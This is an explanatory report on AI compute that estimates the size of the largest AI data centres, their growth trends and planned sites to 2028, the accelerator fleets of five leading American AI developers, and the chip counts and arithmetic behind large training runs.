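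Google owns more AI chips than any of these companies but has no site among the top five. Its largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 637,000 H100e in a slightly earlier version of Epoch AI's ranking. Google spreads its accelerators over many campuses, so its rank depends on whether a list counts nearby campuses separately. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of campuses that can train a model together. At the start of 2026, Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reported that SemiAnalysis placed Google's groups around Omaha and Columbus in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth.

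That ranking does not show that Google had more AI computing power in one area than Amazon had at New Carlisle, because the Google groups also do ordinary cloud work. SemiAnalysis thought about 500 megawatts of the more than one gigawatt around Columbus was for AI. In Epoch AI's June data, Google's sites at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs together had about 380,000 H100e, compared with 686,000 at New Carlisle.

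### Power and computing speed give different rankings

At the beginning of November, New Carlisle was still the largest site by electrical power, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But Colossus 2 already had 36% more computing power, because its chips do more arithmetic per watt. A megawatt of IT power can run Trainium2s that provide about 750 H100e of computing power, or GB200s that provide about 1,200. Colossus 2 now leads on both measures, while New Carlisle still has more electrical power than Abilene but 20% less computing power.

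The order by power was uncertain. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 was 10%, well within the margin of error of Epoch AI's power estimates. Counting the power of whole buildings might also have reversed the order. Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other loads add 20% to the IT power at Amazon's sites, and 40% at sites whose owners are not hyperscalers. Under those assumptions, New Carlisle would have had about 1,240 megawatts in total and Colossus 2 about 1,320.

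Improving chips also make the record for computing speed at one site grow faster than the record for power. Since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, the power record has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year, while the speed record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Computing speed per megawatt at the leading sites has therefore been rising by about 40% a year.

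### The seven-month doubling

To get the seven-month figure, Epoch AI took only the largest site at each date, from August 2024 to the end of May 2026, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its H100e. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by a constant factor. The result is approximately:

**Largest site (H100e) = 93,000 × 3.3^t**

Here t is the number of years since 11 August 2024. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3, or 7.0 months.

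The trend gives 1.6 million H100e for 1 January 2027 (90% interval about 1.2 to 2.1 million) and 5.2 million for 1 January 2028 (about 3.6 to 7.6 million). These intervals allow for scatter around the line but assume that growth continues at a steady rate.

The trend is fitted to only about ten records, each with its own errors. To see how much these errors matter, Epoch AI randomly altered the sizes and dates 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. Ninety per cent of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling every five to ten months. The original fit also included the two records for Prometheus that Epoch AI has since removed in revisions.

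The trend has held up since June, however. It projected 1.4 million H100e for the beginning of December, close to the current estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2. Growth from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100e in the 27 months since September 2024 also works out to one doubling every seven months, without using the Prometheus figures.

### Planned sites to 2028

Several sites under construction are projected to be larger than any running today. The table compares each site's projected size with the trend for the same date. For Fairwater Wisconsin, this means extending the trend slightly beyond April 2028, where Epoch AI's own projection ends.

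| Site | Chip owner | Projected date | IT power (MW) | H100e | Trend (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, third building | SpaceXAI | February 2027 | 1,531 | 1.8 million | 1.9 million |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google (unconfirmed) | October 2027 | 1,006 | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Meta (unconfirmed) | last quarter of 2027 | 1,133 | 2.3 million | 3.9–5.2 million |
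| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | first quarter of 2028 | 1,632 | 4.1 million | 5.2–7.0 million |
| New Carlisle, expanded | Amazon | March 2028 | 1,925 | 1.7 million | 6.7 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, complete | Microsoft | May 2028 | 2,263 | 4.5 million | about 8 million |

Colossus 2 would be close to the trend in February. The record would then fall behind the trend, because nothing much larger should open until late 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected the record to return to trend around the end of 2027, partly because it projected 3.5 million H100e at Cedar Rapids. In November, Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) lowered this projection to 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) gives Hyperion slightly more than before. But even if Hyperion opens on schedule, the record will have grown 2.8-fold in 13 to 16 months, doubling every nine to eleven months.

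An unknown site could still fill the gap, but it would have to be well under way already, since large sites usually take at least a year to build and often two or more. Epoch AI reviewed all the sites it knew of that could plausibly become the largest and concluded that growth through 2028 was unlikely to be faster than the trend.

Plans for individual sites also change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the 900-megawatt site next door. Another OpenAI site, in nearby Shackelford County, could have 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2028.

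### What delays them

Electricity supply has caused the clearest delays. At Prometheus, twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished in August 2026 but were still waiting for gas plants. A drone flight over one of the plants that month showed no turbines running, only three small diesel generators. Epoch AI expected six tents to get power at the end of November. The other six depend on a third plant and may stand idle until mid-2028.

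SpaceXAI has avoided some of this wait by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. Cooling may be the tighter limit on its next expansion. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have about 1,390 megawatts of permanent cooling in 2027 but 1,531 megawatts of IT power, so SpaceXAI would need mobile coolers to run everything at once.

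Construction can also take longer than the owner planned. A regulatory filing gave 12 September 2026 as the completion date for the first building at Goodnight, but an image from April showed that workers had only begun installing its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026) therefore moved its estimated opening date to mid-December, based on how long similar buildings took at Abilene.

Chip supply affects how much computing power a finished building contains. The projections for late 2027 and 2028 assume much more efficient chips than those in use today. Goodnight's first two buildings would have about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, like current Blackwell sites, but the rest would have about 2,200, because Epoch AI expects the site to include Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. If Rubin chips were scarce and the owner used B300s throughout, Goodnight would have about 1.2 million H100e instead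 of 2.0 million, even if every building opened on time. Hyperion's projection depends even more on newer chips, because it assumes about 2,540 H100e per megawatt, more than twice the ratio at any of the large sites running today. With current chips, Hyperion would have roughly two million H100e.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. Its latest estimate for the site is 5% higher. Both figures are Epoch AI's own, so the comparison is not an independent check, but SpaceX's chip counts support about three-quarters of the total.

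The same forecast was less accurate about dates. Epoch AI expected five sites to pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, by July 2026. On its current figures, New Carlisle did so in March instead of January, Colossus 2 in June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. The other two, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus, still fall short even if cooling and other loads add 40% to their IT power. Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta a borderline case for March and expected Prometheus to pass one gigawatt in May.

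Fairwater Wisconsin has also been delayed. The November forecast was for the first building to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be finished by September 2027. The first building opened on 16 April. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now forecasts completion in May 2028, after Microsoft replaced the original plan for part of the site with a new nine-building design.

Epoch AI's June 2026 data contained another set of projections. Colossus 2 passed 1.1 million H100e about two weeks earlier than projected. The date for completing Abilene, 1 November, has not moved, although Epoch AI had hoped for the third quarter when it reviewed the Stargate sites in the spring. Most of the others were late:

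- New Carlisle's latest two buildings opened in October instead of June.
- Prometheus was to have a million H100e by October 2026, and should now come close to that in July 2027.
- Cedar Rapids was to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November, but on 23 November it was still under construction.
- Goodnight's first building slipped from June to December.

Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle also reached a million Trainium2 chips in late March 2026, later than the January date You et al. had expected.

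Delays have been much more common than early openings, so some of the openings planned for 2027 and 2028 will probably be late too. That would put the record further below the seven-month trend.

Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was already a gigawatt cluster, but according to Epoch AI's figures it didn't reach that size until June. In July 2025 he set a target for xAI of 50 million H100e within five years, which is two and a half times what all chip makers together had sold by the end of 2025.

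So far the company is ahead of the pace it needs to reach Musk's target. When he set it, Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, and capacity would have had to grow 2.8-fold each year to reach 50 million. The two Memphis sites together now have about 1.75 million, so capacity must grow about 2.5-fold each year until mid-2030. Finding enough electricity may be harder. At Colossus 2's present efficiency, 50 million H100e would need about 42 gigawatts of IT power. With chips as efficient as those projected for Hyperion, they would need about 20 gigawatts, still more than the 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database combined.

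## How many accelerators does each leading American developer use?

OpenAI probably used more AI computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s. Google DeepMind used a similar amount and may have used more. The 2025 figures in the table below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the 2024 figures come from the explorer's documentation.

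| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× |
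| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0× |

The figures count chips used for experiments, training and inference, including chips that are sometimes idle. Epoch AI has not published comparable figures for any later date, so estimates for 2026 have to rely on contracts, securities filings and information about individual sites.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published the electrical capacity of its whole fleet over several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025.

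Epoch AI treats the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power. It allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, and for a 10% chance that the figure also covers cooling and other building loads. It thinks OpenAI's total is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. Its median estimate after these adjustments is 1.95 gigawatts.

The next step depends on which chips used that power. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia chips in 2025 and reportedly rents most of them on long contracts, so older chips stay in use as new ones arrive. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales that year, excluding chips made for China and allowing a few months for installation. On that assumption, OpenAI had about three Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) for every two Blackwells (the GB200's generation) at the end of 2025, plus some older chips.

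With the assumed mix of chips, OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would have powered 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 1.1 to 1.2 million actual GPUs. The total would have been 1.34 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 2.36 million if all were GB200s.

The estimate depends most on what "1.9 gigawatts" measures. If it measures the power used by whole buildings, the estimate falls to just over a million H100e. Two smaller uncertainties are how much power the networking and other equipment needs and how quickly OpenAI's suppliers installed the newer chips. Each could change the estimate by roughly 15% in either direction.

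The estimate of 1.64 million H100e, based on reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, supports the higher reading of the power figure. Its 90% interval is wider, at 1.14 to 2.41 million. There is also a hint in Nvidia's annual report, which mentions that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud providers. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's fleet equaled about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold.

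### Anthropic

The estimate for Anthropic starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's leaked memo. OpenAI sent the memo to investors in April 2026, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's fleet is harder to convert to H100e because it includes Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs. As a group, the TPUs and Nvidia chips provide about 977 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2 provides about 762, after a small adjustment. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of Anthropic's power, mainly because New Carlisle alone had over 600 megawatts. The calculation is then:

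1,377 MW × (52% × 762 + 48% × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Trainium's 52% would be about 820,000 chips, or 59% of the 1.4 million that Amazon had deployed by early 2026. That is a plausible share for Amazon's largest outside customer. Trainium2s are slower than Nvidia's recent chips, so Anthropic may have used about as many physical chips as OpenAI, with a third less computing power.

Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e. Total power matters much more. Across Epoch AI's range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, the estimate goes from about 0.86 to 1.63 million H100e if everything else stays the same.

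Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, which suggests a smaller fleet. If the two had paid the same price per H100e and increased their spending at the same pace, Anthropic would have had 42% of OpenAI's 1.64 million H100e, or about 690,000.

That figure is probably too low, because two of Amazon's campuses could account for nearly all of it, and Anthropic was also renting TPUs and Nvidia chips. New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi had about 200,000. At least one industry analyst says the Mississippi site also serves Anthropic, though this is less certain than for New Carlisle.

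Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, explains much of the difference. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If the reported total of $6.8 billion for 2025 is right, spending nearly doubled from the first half of that year to the second. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $7.3 billion from a leaked draft, which would make the increase larger.

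The prospectus also allows a check on the price. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first, an annual rate of $13.4 billion. For 1.19 million H100e, that is about $1.29 an hour each, within the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI uses for the long contracts Meta signed in 2025.

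So Anthropic could have had the capacity in the memo while paying a normal price. The true price was probably somewhat lower than $1.29, since the fleet grew during the quarter and the bill covers more than chips. A lower price is also plausible because Trainiums and TPUs tend to be cheaper than Nvidia GPUs.

### Google DeepMind

The number of accelerators DeepMind uses depends mainly on how Google divides its fleet. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI estimates about 1.23 million were in Nvidia chips and 3.73 million in TPUs. About 3.4 million of the total were running.

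Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025. But DeepMind's share is not simply the other half. Google Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, while the internal half includes search, advertising, maps and other products. Epoch AI's median assumptions are that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

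50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 35% is partly inferred from Google's competitors. Epoch AI thinks Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and that Anthropic was probably using less than a million H100e for inference. Business use of Gemini therefore probably also needed less than a million of the cloud half's H100e, which totaled up to two million.

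The best evidence for the internal half is an expense that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports for shared activities, mainly AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. DeepMind also pays less for computing, because it mostly uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind may have used around a million H100e for research alone, though it calls the evidence weak.

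SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's computing. This is hard to reconcile with an even split between cloud and internal use, because training would then take 80% of the internal half, and running Gemini for consumers could use the rest, leaving nothing for search or advertising.

The estimate depends most on DeepMind's share. Epoch AI's range for that share, 32% to 67%, gives about 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e, while the uncertainty about how many of Google's chips were running gives about 1.3 to 2.0 million.

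### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta's case is similar, but the competing use is choosing which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Meta's recommendation systems are now large neural networks that need thousands of GPUs to train, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year.

At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 0.46 million H100e of AMD chips. Allowing for installation delays, Epoch AI estimates that about 1.72 million H100e were running. It assigns 52% of that, about 890,000, to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 90,000 that Meta rented from other companies. The full calculation has a median of 996,000 H100e.

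Little direct evidence supports the 52% figure. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the computing capacity Meta added that year to the labs. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business.

That statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the core business includes things other than AI. Suppose that 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and 30% to everything else. The core business would then receive a majority of the total even if recommendation systems got only 30% of the AI spending, or 21% of the total. The labs' share may also have risen during 2025, since Mark Zuckerberg promised them "industry-leading levels of compute" later that year.

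Epoch AI's range for the share is about 33% to 80%, which would give the labs about 0.65 to 1.5 million H100e. Rented capacity matters much less. Meta signed several large cloud contracts in 2025, worth perhaps a combined $7–8 billion a year, but little of that capacity seems to have been running by the end of the year. CoreWeave, for example, reported only two customers above 10% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of the rate in its contract.

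### SpaceXAI

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise, because nearly all its chips were at two sites in Memphis and the company has published the counts. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e, and the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 added 278,000. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity, for a total of 615,000 H100e.

The number of accelerators xAI rents is mostly inferred. In 2024, xAI used 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2, and it may have kept them. SpaceX's prospectus shows that its spending on cloud computing and infrastructure rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025 but does not separate the two. Epoch AI uses a range of 30,000 to 120,000 H100e for the rented total.

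The estimate could depend more on when Colossus 2's second batch of chips started running. Epoch AI's documentation gives a one-in-three chance that part of the batch was running by 31 December, and this version of the estimate is slightly higher, at 635,000 H100e. In the high case, 58% of the batch was running and SpaceXAI had about 775,000 H100e.

### Which rankings are reliable?

The intervals overlap, but some of the rankings are fairly clear. A rough test is to assume that the errors in the five estimates are independent and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI would then have about a 60% chance of being ahead of Google DeepMind, so the top position is close to a toss-up. OpenAI would have about a 90% chance of being ahead of Anthropic, and a slightly higher chance of being ahead of Meta. Anthropic would have about a 70% chance of being ahead of Meta. SpaceXAI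 would have about a 90% chance of being behind Meta, and would almost certainly be behind Anthropic.

Other evidence makes OpenAI's lead over Anthropic more certain. OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025 and spent more than twice as much on computing. Some errors, such as a wrong figure for the power needs of Nvidia's chips, would also move both estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more.

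Meta's ranking below OpenAI is also fairly certain. Meta had about 1.72 million H100e of AI chips running in total, and its labs would have needed nearly all of them to match OpenAI.

### Who owns the chips?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI rented its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Friar writes that OpenAI prefers partnering to owning because it keeps the company's balance sheet light and lets it spread its contracts across suppliers and types of hardware.

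Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are the four largest owners of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Google has the most because of its TPUs, which make up three-quarters of its total. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s come to about 920,000 H100e, and it also owns Nvidia GPUs. These companies rent chips to others, supply their own AI teams and use AI in their products. Epoch AI does not know which of the three uses takes the most computing power.

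Capacity can also pass through several companies. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, and since October 2026 it has had a contract to rent Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. The table lists the main arrangements.

| Owner | User | Capacity or price | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | OpenAI | Most of 1.9 GW | End of 2025 |
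| Amazon | Anthropic | Over a million Trainium2s | April 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | TPUs, number undisclosed | Before 2026, with more to come |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to about $3.1 billion a month | Since May 2026, with full capacity due in December |
| SpaceX | Google | 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month | From October 2026 |
| SpaceX | Reflection AI, a model developer | $150 million a month | 2026 |
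| CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius | Meta | Perhaps $7–8 billion a year at full capacity | Mostly from 2026 |

Anthropic is starting to rely less on ordinary cloud contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that the company is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips leased directly, including TPUs from Broadcom for about $161 billion. Partners will provide the land and power and run the buildings day to day. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also invest in the company and develop competing models, and the prospectus lists Anthropic's dependence on them as a risk.

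### The five developers' share of the world total

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers were using 38% of them.

The five developers probably used less than half of the world's operating capacity, but their share would have been close to half if installation was slow. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running worldwide, and Google and Meta also had fewer chips running. That lowers the five developers' total from 6.1 million to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the world's operating capacity. Adding the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could bring the share to about half.

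Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI computing power, and the part their AI labs did not use made up much of the computing power not used by the leading developers. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and work on images, biology and robotics probably used much of the remainder.

The leading developers' share has been rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, from 103,000 H100e, roughly quadrupling each year. The world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world total and kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. They could not keep quadrupling for much longer than that unless the whole industry also sped up.

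Anthropic's 5.7-fold growth in 2025 is less certain because the 2024 estimate is based on spending and the 2025 estimate is based on power. For OpenAI, the two methods gave estimates that differed by about 30% at the end of 2024. If the spending method also overestimates Anthropic's 2024 fleet, the fleet grew more than 5.7-fold.

### How much have they added in 2026?

Google and Meta have disclosed the least about their AI labs. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning capacity to go to cloud customers in 2026, about the same share as in 2025, so DeepMind's computing has probably grown roughly in line with Google's fleet. It is unclear whether DeepMind or Google's cloud customers will use the GPUs from SpaceX. Meta's Prometheus site alone now has an estimated 770,000 H100e, but Meta has not said how much of that capacity its AI labs use. Meta signed another contract with CoreWeave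 in April.

OpenAI's budget is the best guide to the size of its fleet. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 3.8 million H100e over the year. The fleet would have that average if it grew steadily from 1.74 million to about 7 million. At $2 an hour, it would reach only about 4.4 million. Both estimates assume that OpenAI spends the full budget, nearly all of it on renting chips.

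According to Epoch AI, some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5–6 gigawatts of electrical capacity by the end of 2026. That would be about three times OpenAI's capacity a year earlier, and with newer chips it could provide four times the computing power. The forecast is difficult to check from individual sites because OpenAI's only large site with a well-established total is Abilene, which has about a million H100e.

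OpenAI's contracts are much larger, but most of that capacity is not running yet. In April, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, two of them from Amazon. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).

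OpenAI's fleet will also become harder to estimate from Nvidia's sales. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported a six-year contract for 457 megawatts of AMD chips. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reported that OpenAI published the first performance results for its own chip, Jalapeño, in August.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips (about 660,000 H100e) and that Amazon would bring nearly a gigawatt of Trainium capacity online for it by the end of the year. Anthropic still did not have enough computing capacity. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reported in May that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for up to 80-fold.

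Anthropic turned to SpaceX for more capacity, and at first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reported that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) gives total revenue of $14.58 billion, so Anthropic paid about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month. The price will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expects to do in December.

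Neither company has said how many chips that pays for, but Google's contract with SpaceX gives a rough estimate. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 278,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. At the same price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e.

Adding up the known capacity gives a rough total for Anthropic in December 2026:

- about 820,000 H100e at New Carlisle
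- about 200,000 in Mississippi, if that site also serves Anthropic
- about 940,000 from SpaceX, if it delivers everything on time
- about 650,000 in TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, if Anthropic has kept what it was renting a year earlier

The total is about 2.6 million H100e, more than twice the estimate for the end of 2025. It leaves out the TPUs Anthropic has added since then and new capacity from CoreWeave and Microsoft, so the true total could be considerably higher. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI, in the April memo, forecast that Anthropic would have 3–4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, that would be 2.6 to 3.5 million H100e.

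Anthropic's spending is no longer a good measure of the size of its fleet. Google's price for SpaceX's GPUs works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the typical price of a long contract in 2025. If Anthropic pays a similar price, SpaceX could account for a much larger share of Anthropic's bill than of its computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the total value of the contracts in the prospectus at roughly $800 billion through 2036, but the prospectus does not give the number of chips or gigawatts.

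SpaceXAI may now have less computing power for its own models than it did a year ago, even though SpaceX owns far more chips. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e left after Anthropic took Colossus 1. The two Memphis sites have since grown to a combined total of about 1.75 million H100e. Subtracting about 940,000 for Anthropic, 278,000 for Google and 45,000 for Reflection AI leaves just under 500,000 for SpaceXAI and Cursor, which SpaceX bought this year.

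That estimate depends heavily on Anthropic paying the same price as Google. If the older chips at Colossus 1 are cheaper per H100e, Anthropic has more and SpaceXAI has less. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reported that the company had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity on 30 September, while Epoch AI estimated that the two Memphis sites had about 1.3 gigawatts of IT power in early November. SpaceX may have capacity elsewhere, or its figure may include cooling and other loads.

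SpaceXAI could get some of the chips back fairly soon. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that either company can give 90 days' notice to end one of their two agreements from January 2027 and the other from March, so both could end by late May. Elon Musk expects the opposite, and said in November that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, according to *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

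## How many accelerators work together on one training run?

The largest number a developer has given for a named training run is "more than 100,000" GPUs, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's whole fleet was already more than ten times that size at the end of 2025. At any given time, developers use most of their chips to serve users or run experiments, and the chips are spread across many sites.

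### Training, experiments and inference

In 2025 OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI. The R&D share was higher in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on R&D.

Only a small part of R&D computing goes to final training runs, which produce the released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and 9.6% of that on final runs. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had just gone public. The rest of the spending goes to smaller experiments, generating artificial training data and models that are never released. If OpenAI's share was still about 10% in 2025, final runs took about 5% of its total computing.

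Experiments take so much compute because a mistake in a final run is expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long run.

These percentages are shares of a year's spending. A final run can occupy a much larger share of the fleet while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100e by the middle of the year, and GPT-4.5 would have used 20% to 50% of that.

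A larger fleet of accelerators does not always lead to a larger training run. GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had far more chips by then.

### Calculating the size of a run

Four numbers determine how much computation a run does:

**Operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed used for the model's own calculations. The rest is lost to waiting for data, memory or other chips.

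Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, is a good example because Meta published most of the inputs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.65 × 10²⁵ operations. The AI company Ceramic gives 16,000 GPUs and a utilisation of 40%. At 16-bit precision, an H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. The run would therefore have taken:

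3.65 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

Utilisation matters as much as the number of chips. The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but a utilisation of about 11%, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. At that rate, they do as much useful work as about 140,000 of the same GPUs would at 40% utilisation.

The same formula works for a whole site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, using 16-bit speeds. The site had about 388,000 H100e at the time. With a utilisation of 40%, it could do:

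388,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁶ operations a month

Dividing by 23 gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations per run. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that was trained with about as much computation as GPT-4.

By this measure Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100e, could now do about 87 GPT-4-sized runs a month. But its owner does not use the whole site for a single run. In April 2026 Musk posted that it was training seven models at once (Basenor, *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*, 2026).

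### Chip counts of actual runs

| Run | Developer | Date | Accelerators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | Developer |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2024 | 40,000–100,000 H100s | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | Perhaps 200,000, mostly H100s | Size of the site |
| LongCat-Flash | Meituan | 2025 | "Tens of thousands" | Developer |
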